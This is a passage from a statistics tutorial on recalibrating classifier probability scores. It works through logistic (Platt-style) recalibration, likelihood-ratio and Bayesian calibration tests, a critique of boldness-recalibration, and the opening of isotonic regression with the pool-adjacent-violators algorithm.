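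Number the cases in the fitting set from 1 to n. Case i has a score pᵢ, with log-odds xᵢ = logit(pᵢ), and an outcome yᵢ of 1 or 0. The map gives it the corrected score

qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·xᵢ + b)))

The probability of the observed outcome is qᵢ for a positive case and 1 − qᵢ for a negative one. If the cases are independent, the probability of all n outcomes together is the product

L(a, b) = Πᵢ qᵢ^yᵢ (1 − qᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

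This is the Bernoulli likelihood. Its negative logarithm is the total log loss, or n times the average log loss, so the a and b that maximize the likelihood also minimize the log loss.

As Guthrie and Franck note, this is the likelihood of a logistic regression with a single predictor, logit(p), so any statistics program can do the fit. When the analyst regresses the outcomes on logit(p), the coefficient is a and the intercept is b. Entering p instead of logit(p) by mistake gives Platt's curve on raw probabilities, with the flaws already described.

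### Two equations that the best fit satisfies

Write η for a·x + b. One case contributes log(1 + e^η) − y·η to the total log loss, and the derivative of this with respect to η is q − y, the corrected score minus the outcome. Raising b by a small amount raises η by the same amount, and raising a raises it by x times as much. At the minimum both derivatives are zero:

Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

Σᵢ xᵢ(qᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

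Statisticians call these the score equations, in an unrelated sense of "score".

The equation for b makes the corrected scores add up to the number of positive cases, so their mean equals the observed rate. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *BRcal*, give an example with 5,000 house sales in Wayne County, Michigan, in 2010. A model built on data from early 2005, before the recession, gave these sales a mean foreclosure probability of 0.38, but 79.7% were foreclosures. The fit was a = 1.27 and b = 2.41, which raised the mean score to 0.80, matching the observed rate. This match is not evidence that the map works, because the equation guarantees it on any data used for fitting.

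The equation for a makes the errors q − y uncorrelated with the old log-odds x. If the corrected scores were still too extreme, the errors would tend to be positive where x is high and negative where x is low, and a smaller a would reduce the log loss.

Both equations can hold while the map is wrong at every score. Suppose the corrected scores give 5 too many positives at log-odds of −2, 10 too few at 0 and 5 too many at 2. The errors add up to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by its log-odds x.

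An analyst can also weight the cases. Mishra and colleagues do this for risk scores that decide who gets treatment, such as the 10-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5% above which American guidelines recommended statins. They give the most weight to cases with event rates near the threshold. The fit then makes the weighted errors sum to zero, so the mean corrected score may no longer match the overall rate. The estimates of a and b also become less precise because the other cases count for less.

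### An example with 300 cases

Suppose a classifier uses only three scores.

| Score | Cases | Positives implied by the scores | Actual positives | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 11 | 20 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 60 | 0.667 |

The scores are too extreme, and their mean of 0.473 is above the observed rate of 0.4. There is usually no formula for the best a and b, but these numbers allow an exact solution:

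1. The observed odds are 20/90 = 2/9 at a score of 0.1, 40/60 = 2/3 at 0.5 and 60/30 = 2 at 0.9.
2. The map turns old odds into e^b times the old odds to the power a. At 0.5 the old odds are 1, so e^b = 2/3 and b = −0.405.
3. At 0.9 the old odds are 9, so (2/3)·9^a = 2. This gives 9^a = 3 and a = 1/2.
4. At 0.1 the old odds are 1/9, and (2/3)·(1/9)^(1/2) = 2/9, which matches too.

The corrected scores are 0.182, 0.400 and 0.667, the observed frequencies. All the errors cancel within each group, so both score equations hold.

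The total log loss falls from 200.2 to 176.7. Giving every case the base rate of 0.4 as its probability would have produced a loss of 201.9, so the original scores were barely better than the base rate, even though their order carried information. A shift alone, with the scale *a* fixed at 1, would have reduced the loss to only 194.6.

The fitted map also applies to scores outside the fitting set. A new score of 0.99 has odds of 99. The square root is 9.95, two thirds of that is 6.63, and the corrected probability is 0.869. No case in the fitting set had a score above 0.9, so this figure relies entirely on the line staying straight beyond that point.

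### Why the search finds a single answer

The second derivatives of the total log loss form a two-by-two matrix, the Hessian:

H = Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) · [xᵢ², xᵢ; xᵢ, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If a changes in proportion to u and b in proportion to v, the curvature in that direction is

Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(u·xᵢ + v)²

A sum of squares with positive weights is never negative, so the log loss is convex and the log-likelihood is concave. A search therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the best fit. The sum is zero only if u·xᵢ + v is zero for every case, which requires all the scores to be equal. With identical scores, the data determine a·x + b but not a and b separately. If the scores differ, there is at most one best fit. Lin and colleagues proved this for Platt's curve.

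This convexity depends on using b as the parameter, because the log loss is not always convex in δ = e^b. Guthrie and Franck also found in practice that searching over log δ was more efficient than searching over δ.

Newton's method uses the Hessian to reach the minimum quickly. At the current a and b, it approximates the log loss by a quadratic bowl with the same slope and curvature, then jumps to the bottom of the bowl:

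(new a, new b) = (a, b) − H⁻¹g

where g contains the sums Σ xᵢ(qᵢ − yᵢ) and Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ). For the 300 cases, a search that starts by giving everyone the base rate goes as follows:

| Step | a | b | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.405 | 201.9 |
| 1 | 0.458 | −0.338 | 177.0 |
| 2 | 0.498 | −0.403 | 176.7 |
| 3 | 0.500 | −0.405 | 176.7 |

Starting from the uncorrected scores, with a = 1 and b = 0, the first step lands at a = 0.21 and lowers the loss. A longer step could overshoot and raise it, so Lin and colleagues halve the step until the loss drops by enough. They compared this procedure with Platt's original code on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. The results were the same on one dataset, but on the other Platt's code averaged 589 numerical overflows per problem and sometimes stopped at a worse fit. His code computed 1 − q by subtraction, which gives exactly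 zero when q is very close to 1, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Writing the loss as log(1 + e^η) − y·η avoids computing 1 − q.

### Standard errors and sample size

The Hessian also shows how precise the fit is. A steep bowl means that small changes in a or b make the outcomes much less probable, so the data pin the two numbers down. The inverse of H at the minimum estimates their variances and covariance. In the example,

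H = [175.6, 8.0; 8.0, 60.4]

and the standard errors are 0.076 for a and 0.129 for b. A 95% confidence interval for a runs from 0.35 to 0.65, so the scores are clearly overconfident. The corrected value of 0.99 is much less certain. Its interval runs from 0.77 to 0.93, even if the straight line is right.

The standard error of a has a useful form:

SE(a) = 1/√(n · w · v)

where w is the mean of q(1 − q) and v is the variance of the old log-odds, with each case weighted by its q(1 − q). In the example w is 0.20 and v is 2.89. More cases with the same mix of scores and outcomes leave w and v alone, so the standard error shrinks with the square root of n:

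| Cases | Positives | Standard error of a | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.131 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 300 | 120 | 0.076 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 0.024 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Most published guidance on sample size comes from medicine, where researchers estimate a, the calibration slope, when they test a risk model on new patients. An old rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, cite a review in which just under half of the validation studies had fewer than 100 events.

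Even 100 events often leave the slope imprecisely estimated. Snell, Archer and colleagues (*External validation of clinical prediction models*, 2021) simulated tests of a well-calibrated model for deep-vein thrombosis. With 461 patients and about 100 events, the 95% interval for the slope had an average width of 0.46, so a typical interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2. Doubling the sample cut the width to 0.33, and a width of 0.2 required 2,430 patients and 531 events. For a model of deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, Riley, Snell and colleagues (*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, 2024) calculated that a width of 0.3 needs 949 patients and a width of 0.2 needs 2,137. In both sets of figures, the width is very nearly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size.

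The spread of the scores matters as much as the number of cases, because v is also in the formula. If the scores are close together, very different slopes can fit the data almost equally well. When Snell and colleagues gave the log-odds a standard deviation of only 0.2, the average interval was wider than 1 even with about 500 events.

These sample sizes are for measuring a, and Riley and colleagues say they do not cover updating a model. Improving the scores can take far fewer cases. By a standard large-sample approximation, estimating two numbers from n cases adds about 1/n to the average log loss on new cases. In the 300-case example, the correction lowers the average log loss by 0.078. If the observed frequencies were the true ones, fitting the map on only 100 such cases would add about 0.010 through estimation error and still keep most of the benefit.

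When scores are already nearly calibrated, the same approximation predicts little gain from recalibrating them. Guthrie and Franck's fit to FiveThirtyEight's 868 hockey forecasts lowers the total log loss only from 574.3 to 572.2, even though its a = 1.40 looks like a sizeable correction. On average, fitting two numbers makes the total about 1 too low on the fitting cases and about 1 too high on the same number of new ones, so only about 0.1 of the 2.1 improvement would be expected to remain on new games. The likelihood-ratio test makes this comparison formal.

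Refitting the whole classifier takes more data than fitting a recalibration map. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports that refitting or revising a model at each update never did better than recalibrating it, and often needed substantially more data to do as well.

### Few positives and dependent cases

If positives are rare, q(1 − q) is close to q, and its sum over the cases is close to the number of positives. For a fitting set of 10,000 cases with 20 positives, the sum is about 20. In the 300-case example, the mean of q(1 − q) is 0.20, so 100 such cases give the same sum.

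GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved nine of the 87 conjectures, and the best fit to the bin means is a = 1.5 and b = −3.1. The standard error of a is 0.6, so the data are compatible with scales from about 0.2 to 2.7 and give little indication of whether to spread the scores out or pull them together.

Less visibly, dependence between cases can make the reported standard errors too small. The likelihood is a product because it treats the cases as independent, and Guthrie and Franck leave dependent forecasts to future work. If an analyst accidentally duplicates every row of the fitting set, the fitted a and b stay the same but the reported standard errors shrink by a factor of 1.41, even though the copies add no information. Several scans from one patient, or several questions about one document, can have a similar effect because they partly repeat the same information.

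When cases come in groups of m and the errors within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is larger by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ than if the cases were independent. If the 300 cases came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 2.8, and the standard error of the shift would rise from 0.13 to about 0.22. The usual remedies are standard errors that allow for the grouping, or a bootstrap that refits the map many times on random resamples of whole groups.

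### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

Scores of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so the regression cannot use them as they are. The usual fix, called clipping, replaces 0 with a number slightly above it and 1 with a number slightly below it. The BRcal package moves them by 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ by default, which makes their log-odds about ±36.

Such a tiny adjustment looks harmless but can ruin the fit. Add 20 cases with a score of exactly 1 to the 300-case example, and let 16 of them be positive, which is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at a stated confidence of 100. The best fit then depends heavily on the clipping:

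| Replacement for 1 | a | 0.1 becomes | 0.9 becomes | 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 1 − 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| *Observed frequency* | | *0.18* | *0.67* | *0.80* |

In the third row, 6% of the cases flatten the map for all the others. Each wrong answer with log-odds of 36 adds roughly 36a + b to the log loss, so the four wrong answers add about 144a, and the fit lowers a to reduce that loss.

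Some scores of exactly 1 result from rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, any log-odds above about 17 become a probability of exactly 1. If the classifier computes log-odds internally, as most neural networks do, using them directly is better, though very large values can still dominate the fit. When confidence is stated in whole percentages, 100% plausibly means anything above 99.5%, so clipping at 0.99 or 0.995 makes more sense than clipping at the limit of the computer's precision. Refitting with a second clipping value takes seconds and shows whether the choice affects the fit.

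Another option is to leave scores of exactly 1 out of the fit and replace them with their own observed frequency. In the example, they would become 0.80 while a score of 0.99 would become 0.87, so the correction would not preserve the original order.

### When the scale runs to infinity

The data are separable when every positive case has a higher score than every negative case. Increasing a, while adjusting b to keep the turning point between the two groups, then moves the corrected scores closer to 1 for the positives and 0 for the negatives. The log loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite a minimizes it. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* credits Albert and Anderson with the general result that finite estimates exist only when the data are not separable, and names strong effects and scarce information as the two main causes of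 separation. A fitting set with only one positive case is separable if that case has the highest score.

The software may not give a warning. Some programs stop after a fixed number of steps and print whatever estimates they have reached. According to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, such estimates are rather arbitrary and depend on settings such as the convergence criterion. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends checking for an extremely large standard error.

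Platt's remedy was to replace the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, the targets are

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a positive case and 1/(N₋ + 2) for a negative one

Adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each class gives these target frequencies. Because no target is 0 or 1, the log loss goes to infinity as a corrected score approaches either value. Lin and colleagues used this to prove that a finite best fit always exists.

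The perfect hockey ranker from earlier, which gave 0.95 to all 53 home wins and 0.85 to all 47 losses, is a separated dataset. Its softened targets are 54/55 for wins and 1/49 for losses. With these targets, the best fit is a = 6.5 and b = −15.1, which turns 0.95 into 0.98 and 0.85 into 0.02. In the 300-case example, softening changes a only from 0.500 to 0.492.

A second remedy is Firth's penalty, which multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of H. As a goes to infinity, all the q(1 − q) terms shrink to zero and so does the determinant, so the penalty always keeps the estimates finite. The penalty can also make the mean corrected score differ from the observed rate, and researchers who need unbiased predictions correct the intercept afterwards. Collecting more cases until the separation disappears also works, but *Bring More Data!* found this less efficient than applying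 Firth's correction to the original sample.

A prior on a and b is more flexible. Its natural centre is a = 1 and b = 0, which means no correction. If the prior for a has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 300 cases outweigh it, and the estimate of a moves only from 0.50 to about 0.51. With a tenth as many cases in the same proportions, it moves to about 0.59. Ordinary penalised regression shrinks a towards 0, which pulls every score towards the base rate. Some machine-learning libraries apply such a penalty by default. Adding logit(p) to the regression as a fixed term and penalising only the departure from it centres the penalty at a = 1.

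The simplest remedy for a small fitting set is to hold a at 1 and estimate only b. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes both this fit, with the original log-odds as the fixed term, and the two-number fit for stroke patients. Pavlou and colleagues calculate that a standard error below 0.15 requires 50 to 100 events for the shift and 40 to 280 for the slope. The intercept-only fit suits the nine solved conjectures, where the level is badly wrong and the scale is unknown. It would be a poor choice for the 300 cases, where most of the improvement comes from the scale. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* uses a sequence of tests to choose between no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full revision of the model.

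### Cross-fitting

Holding out a fitting set takes cases away from training, which hurts when data are scarce. Platt suggested cross-validation as an alternative to a hold-out set. It works as follows:

1. Divide the available cases into, say, five parts.
2. Train the classifier on four parts and use it to score the fifth. Repeat until every case has a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
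3. Fit a and b to all these scores together.
4. Train the final classifier on all the cases and apply the map to its scores.

Cross-fitting uses every case both to train the final classifier and to fit the map, but no case's outcome influences the score it contributes to the fit. However, the map is fitted to scores from five classifiers, each trained on 80% of the data, and the final classifier may be somewhat better or differently calibrated. Training a large neural network five times also takes a lot of compute, so a separate fitting set is often more practical.

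The map also needs to be tested on cases that were not used to fit it. Fitting a second map to the corrected scores on the same cases always gives a perfect slope and intercept (a = 1 and b = 0), even if the original scores are random numbers. If it gave any other values, the two maps would combine into a single map with a lower log loss than the first, which already had the lowest log loss of any such map on those cases.

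The log loss on the fitting set is less misleading. For a two-number map, the total is only about 2 lower than it would be on the same number of new cases. In the 300-case example, the improvement of 23.5 would shrink to about 21.5 on 300 new cases. The gap is larger for more flexible corrections, so comparing methods on the fitting set unfairly favours them.

Cross-validation can supply the test cases here as well. The analyst fits the map on four fifths of the fitting set, corrects the scores in the remaining fifth, repeats this for each fifth and computes the log loss over all the corrected scores. The analyst then fits the final map on the whole fitting set. Cases from the same patient or document have to stay in the same fifth, or the fit will include near-copies of the test cases. If the analyst also uses the data to choose the clipping value, the strength of a penalty or whether to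 estimate *a*, they have to repeat that choice in each round, using only the four fifths on which they fit the map.

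## Testing whether recalibration is needed, and how bold to be

If scores are already calibrated, the correct map has a = 1 and b = 0, and the fitted values differ from these only by chance. The analyst can therefore also use the fitted map to test calibration, by checking whether the corrected scores match the outcomes better than the original scores to a degree that chance would not explain.

### The likelihood-ratio test

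Let D be the drop in total log loss when the fitted map replaces the original scores. It cannot be negative, because a = 1 and b = 0 is one of the maps the fit can choose. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice this drop:

λ = −2 log[L(1, 0)/L(â, b̂)] = 2D

where â and b̂ are the maximum-likelihood estimates. If the scores are calibrated and the fitting set is large, λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each fitted number. The p-value is the probability that calibrated scores would give a statistic at least as large as the one observed. With two degrees of freedom it has a simple formula:

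p = e^(−λ/2) = e^(−D)

For the 300 cases fitted earlier, the total log loss fell from 200.2 to 176.7, so λ = 47.0 and p is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. A test at the 5% level rejects calibration when λ is above 5.99, which means D is above 3.0.

Because the test covers both numbers at once, a rejection doesn't show which of them is wrong. Fitting b alone first, with a held at 1, splits λ into two parts with one degree of freedom each. For the 300 cases, the shift accounts for 11.3 and the scale for 35.7, both far above the 5% limit of 3.84. For the 87 open conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempted, the scale contributes only 0.5 of a λ of about 107.

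In small samples the chi-squared distribution may be a poor approximation. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a resampling test that avoids this approximation and works with any measure of miscalibration, including ECE. The analyst keeps the scores fixed, draws many sets of artificial outcomes as if the scores were correct, and computes the measure for each set. The p-value is the share of these values that exceed the value computed from the real outcomes.

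Dependence between cases is more dangerous because it can produce false alarms. For instance, duplicating every row doubles D and so squares the p-value, turning 0.118 into 0.014. Guthrie (2025) extended the method to spatially associated data in *Responsibly Emboldening Predictions via Boldness-Recalibration*, using moose presence as the example.

Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) used this likelihood-ratio test in *Model-Based ROC Curve* as a conventional test to compare their own against. Guthrie and Franck later wrote that nobody appeared to have proposed it before.

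### A posterior probability of calibration

A p-value is not the probability that the scores are calibrated. To approximate that probability, Guthrie and Franck compare two models. In the calibrated model, a = 1 and b = 0. In the uncalibrated model, a and b can take any values. They compare the two with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is twice the total log loss plus log n for each estimated number:

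BIC(calibrated) = 2 × original log loss

BIC(uncalibrated) = 2 × fitted log loss + 2 log n

The Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the outcomes are under the uncalibrated model than under the calibrated one. Its BIC approximation is

BF ≈ exp{−½[BIC(uncalibrated) − BIC(calibrated)]} = e^D/n

and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior probability:

P(calibrated | outcomes) = 1/(1 + BF × prior odds against calibration)

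For the 300 cases, e^D is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and dividing by 300 gives a Bayes factor of 54 million against calibration. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of calibration is about 2 in 100 million.

Since p = e^(−D), the posterior odds in favour of calibration are n × p × the prior odds. The posterior therefore uses the same evidence as the p-value, but the two can support opposite conclusions. With 868 cases and even prior odds, a p-value of 0.05 gives odds of 43 to 1 *in favour* of calibration, a posterior probability of 0.977. This conflict, known as Lindley's paradox, arises because the BIC penalises the uncalibrated model by a factor of n, much as a very vague prior on a and b would. An analyst who expected only modest miscalibration would usually penalise that model less.

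The posterior probability of calibration also depends on the prior. Guthrie and Franck use even prior odds only for illustration. In an example from the guide to their R package, BRcal (2024), lowering the prior probability of calibration from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the posterior from 0.990 to 0.963.

### The hockey study

The posterior probability of 0.990 is for FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of the 868 hockey games. The fitted map has a = 1.40 and b = −0.06, which suggests that the forecasts were too cautious, but λ is only 4.27 and p is 0.118. The fitted map makes the results 8.4 times as probable as the original scores do. The penalty divides this ratio by 868, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.0097. The posterior is high because of this penalty, even though the original scores fit the results less well than the fitted map does.

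The comparison forecaster's scores were random numbers, and its posterior probability of calibration rounds to zero. Guthrie and Franck recalibrated both forecasters by maximum likelihood. They then made both bolder, as explained below, with the minimum posterior probability of calibration set at 95% and at 80%.

| Forecaster | Version | a | Range of scores | Standard deviation | ECE | Posterior |
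|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | Original | 1 | 0.26–0.78 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.9904 |
| | Best fit | 1.40 | 0.18–0.84 | 0.124 | 0.038 | 0.9988 |
| | Bolder, 95% | 1.96 | 0.10–0.91 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.95 |
| | Bolder, 80% | 2.07 | 0.09–0.92 | 0.173 | 0.058 | 0.80 |
| Random numbers | Original | 1 | 0.26–0.77 | 0.146 | 0.124 | 0.0000 |
| | Best fit | 0.07 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.9988 |
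| | Bolder, 95% | 0.38 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| | Bolder, 80% | 0.44 | 0.42–0.66 | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.80 |

The fit treats the two forecasters very differently. It spreads out FiveThirtyEight's scores, which have an AUC of 0.65, and pulls the random ones, with an AUC of 0.51, almost to the base rate of 0.53. Yet both end up with a posterior of 0.9988, for a reason unrelated to hockey:

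1. The analyst recalibrates the scores and then tests the corrected scores on the same games.
2. The second fit returns a = 1 and b = 0, as it always does on the fitting cases, so D = 0.
3. With D = 0 and even prior odds, the posterior odds equal n.
4. The posterior probability is therefore n/(n + 1), and 868/869 = 0.9988.

Guthrie and Franck prove that the maximum-likelihood fit gives the highest posterior that any shift and scale can reach. This maximum depends only on the number of cases, and in their study of 5,000 house sales it is 5,000/5,001, or 0.9998. They advise against making forecasts bolder if the posterior is still low after recalibration. But with even prior odds and more than a few dozen cases, the posterior cannot be low after recalibration, even if the original forecasts were random numbers.

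A forecaster can therefore get a high posterior without skill. Someone who gave every game the observed rate of home wins would also get 0.9988, which is higher than the posterior for FiveThirtyEight's original forecasts. The fitted scales, 1.40 and 0.07, and the spread of the corrected scores show the difference in skill.

The 0.9988 figure also does not measure how well the correction would work on new games, since Guthrie and Franck fitted and assessed it on the same 868. The season was unusual because the pandemic cut each team's schedule from 82 games to 56, all against opponents in its own division. A scale of 1.40 may therefore not suit the next season.

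### When a correction is worth making

*Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) argues that a recalibration method should include a hypothesis test. A test limits how often an analyst alters scores that were already calibrated, needs no bins, and becomes more sensitive as the sample grows. ECE can show which of two models is better calibrated, but is less useful for judging whether a single model is calibrated well enough.

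The test is worth running, but it doesn't directly show whether recalibration will improve future scores. Overfitting accounts for about 2 units of D, so recalibration should help on new cases if D is above 2. Significance at the 5% level requires a D of 3.0. With even prior odds, the posterior favours the recalibrated model only if D exceeds log n, which is 6.8 for 868 games. FiveThirtyEight's D of 2.1 is just above the lowest of these thresholds.

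With very large samples, the test can reject calibration over errors too small to matter. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that a big enough sample will always lead to rejection, because real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the same proportions as in the 300-case example, but needs a scale of only 0.95. The correction would change 0.9 to 0.89 and lower the average log loss by less than 0.0004. With 300 cases the test would almost never detect this, but with 13,000 it would reject calibration about four times in five. The sizes of a and b, with their confidence intervals, show better than the p-value whether the miscalibration matters.

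### Boldness-recalibration

Calibrated forecasts can be too cautious to act on, so Guthrie and Franck add a further step called boldness-recalibration. They define boldness as the standard deviation of the scores, and choose a and b to maximize it while keeping the posterior probability of calibration at or above a level t that the user sets, such as 95%.

With even prior odds, the constraint is a limit on how much the fit can worsen. Let E be the amount by which the bolder scores' total log loss exceeds that of the best fit. The posterior odds of calibration are then n·e^(−E), so the posterior is at least t as long as

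E ≤ log(n(1 − t)/t)

For 868 games and t = 95%, the method spreads the scores as far as it can without raising the total log loss by more than log(868/19) = 3.8. Lowering t to 80% raises this limit only to 5.4, which is why the range in the table hardly changes. The limit also grows slowly with n, so the permitted increase in loss *per case* shrinks. At t = 95%, it falls from 0.0044 with 868 cases to 0.0011 with 5,000. Large samples therefore leave little room for extra boldness, as Guthrie and Franck found in their simulations.

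They defend the method by arguing that some users would accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for forecasts that differ more from the base rate. Event planners, for instance, might want a well-informed worst case for the weather on a particular day. The user also controls the trade-off explicitly. For FiveThirtyEight, the bolder scores raise the total log loss only modestly, from 572.2 for the best fit to 576.0, compared with about 600 for always predicting the base rate.

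But 576.0 is also worse than the 574.3 of FiveThirtyEight's original forecasts, so the bolder forecasts fit these games less well than the cautious ones they are meant to improve on. The likelihood-ratio test also rejects the bolder forecasts at the 5% level, since a posterior of 0.95 corresponds to p = 19/868 = 0.022. Guthrie and Franck report a small improvement in the Brier score, from 0.236 to 0.233, but this may come from binning. Their text gives the original score as 0.2346, and the 0.236 in their table matches the sum of the binned terms.

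Bolder scores keep the games in the same order and have the same AUC, so they add no information about the games and only overstate the differences between them. FiveThirtyEight's lowest score of 0.26 becomes 0.18 under the best fit and 0.10 under 95% boldness-recalibration. If the best fit is right, a bookmaker who believed the 0.10 and offered odds of 9 to 1 would pay back about 1.80 on average for every 1.00 staked.

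The problem is clearer with the random numbers. Guthrie and Franck point out that their method narrows the range of these scores, which was originally 0.26–0.77. But even with the 95% posterior, the adjusted scores range from 0.43 to 0.64 and are five times as spread out as under the best fit. That range implies differences between games that the random numbers contain no information about.

When a decision depends on accurate probabilities, the best-fitting scores are the better choice. A user who finds them too cautious can leave the scores alone and act at a lower probability, and one who wants a worst case can use a confidence interval around the corrected score. Boldness-recalibration is easier to defend as a way to explore how extreme the forecasts could be before they clearly conflict with the data.

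### Simulations with known miscalibration

The true probability of each event is unknown in real data, so Guthrie and Franck also simulated forecasters. They drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, generated outcomes from them, and then added random noise to their log-odds at five levels, including zero. They left one set of the resulting probabilities undistorted and distorted the others to create a "hedger" with scores too close to one half, a "boaster" with scores too extreme, and a "biased" forecaster with scores too high. Sample sizes ran from 30 to 5,000, with 100 repetitions of each.

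As the sample grew, the posterior fell, as it should, for every forecaster except the undistorted ones with little or no noise. In small samples, very noisy hedgers looked calibrated. This is partly reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little should stay near the base rate.

In half of the distorted sets, the miscalibration did not follow a straight line in log-odds. Guthrie and Franck used a function that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998 to describe how people weight probabilities:

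w(p) = exp(−β(−log p)^α)

They found that detection was as good as with straight-line distortions, or better, and that results after recalibration were nearly identical. This is reassuring, but their settings for α and β mostly imitate the straight-line distortions:

| Forecaster | Distortion | 0.1 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | Straight line | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.634 |
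| | Prelec | 0.392 | 0.500 | 0.649 |
| Boaster | Straight line | 0.012 | 0.500 | 0.988 |
| | Prelec | 0.0005 | 0.501 | 0.984 |
| Biased | Straight line | 0.182 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| | Prelec | 0.229 | 0.642 | 0.935 |

Only the boaster's low scores differ much. The simulation therefore shows that the method tolerates mild departures from a straight line and detects scores whose general level or spread is wrong. It is weak evidence about miscalibration of a very different shape. The posterior also could not reveal any curvature left after the correction, since it returns n/(n + 1) whatever the shape.

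### Why passing the test does not prove calibration

A high p-value may only mean that the sample is too small to detect the miscalibration. *Classifier Calibration* describes a passed test as a lack of evidence that the classifier is not calibrated, which is weaker than evidence that it is calibrated.

More data will not always help, because a = 1 and b = 0 is a limited form of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels:

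- **Mean calibration:** the average score equals the overall event rate.
- **Weak calibration:** in addition, the scores are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate, so a = 1 and b = 0.
- **Moderate calibration:** events happen at the stated rate for every score, which is the sense used so far.
- **Strong calibration:** scores are right for every combination of patient characteristics, which is unrealistic in practice.

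The likelihood-ratio test checks only weak calibration. When the miscalibration is a straight line in log-odds, weak and moderate calibration coincide and no test has more power. But the test can miss curved miscalibration, because errors in different parts of the range can offset one another and leave the best-fitting line at or near a = 1 and b = 0. Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated S-shaped miscalibration of this kind. With 1,000 cases, the likelihood-ratio test detected it in 22% of runs. Their own test and the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed events in groups of cases with similar scores, each detected it in more than 99%.

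The Hosmer–Lemeshow result depends on how the analyst groups the cases. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, propose a test that needs no groups. The analyst sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of outcome minus score. If the scores are calibrated, the total fluctuates randomly around zero. If it ends far from zero, this indicates that the scores are too high or too low overall. If it moves far from the straight line between its start and end points, this indicates errors in part of the range, even if they cancel by the end. The test combines the p-values for these two distances into one.

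In their simulations, this test had less power than the likelihood-ratio test against straight-line miscalibration, but it could detect curved miscalibration that the likelihood-ratio test often missed. Running both takes little computation. If the scores pass the likelihood-ratio test but fail the running-total test, they need a correction with a different shape, which refitting a and b will not supply.

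## Isotonic recalibration, and how the methods compare in tests

When a shift and a scale have the wrong shape, the data can supply the shape instead. Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher score never goes with a lower frequency. From all the functions m that never fall, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the fitting set:

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − m(pᵢ))², subject to m(pᵢ) ≤ m(pⱼ) whenever pᵢ ≤ pⱼ

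The result is a list of scores with a corrected probability for each. It has no a or b to interpret.

### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Miriam Ayer and four colleagues published a simple way to find this function in 1955, and Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied it to classifier scores in 2002. The algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by score and treat each one as a block whose value is its outcome, 0 or 1. Cases with the same score start in one block, whose value is their share of positives.
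2. Starting from the lowest score, compare each block with the next. If the value falls, merge the two blocks and give the new block the share of positives among all its cases.
3. Compare the merged block with the one before it, and keep merging backwards until the values no longer fall.
4. Carry on to the highest score. The corrected probability for each score is the value of its block.

Take five cases with these scores and outcomes:

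| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The step from 0 to 1 is allowed. The next step, from 1 down to 0, is not, so those two cases merge into a block with value 0.5. The block before it has value 0 and the last two cases have value 1, so no further merges are needed. The total squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible for a non-decreasing function. The same values also minimise the log loss on the fitting set.

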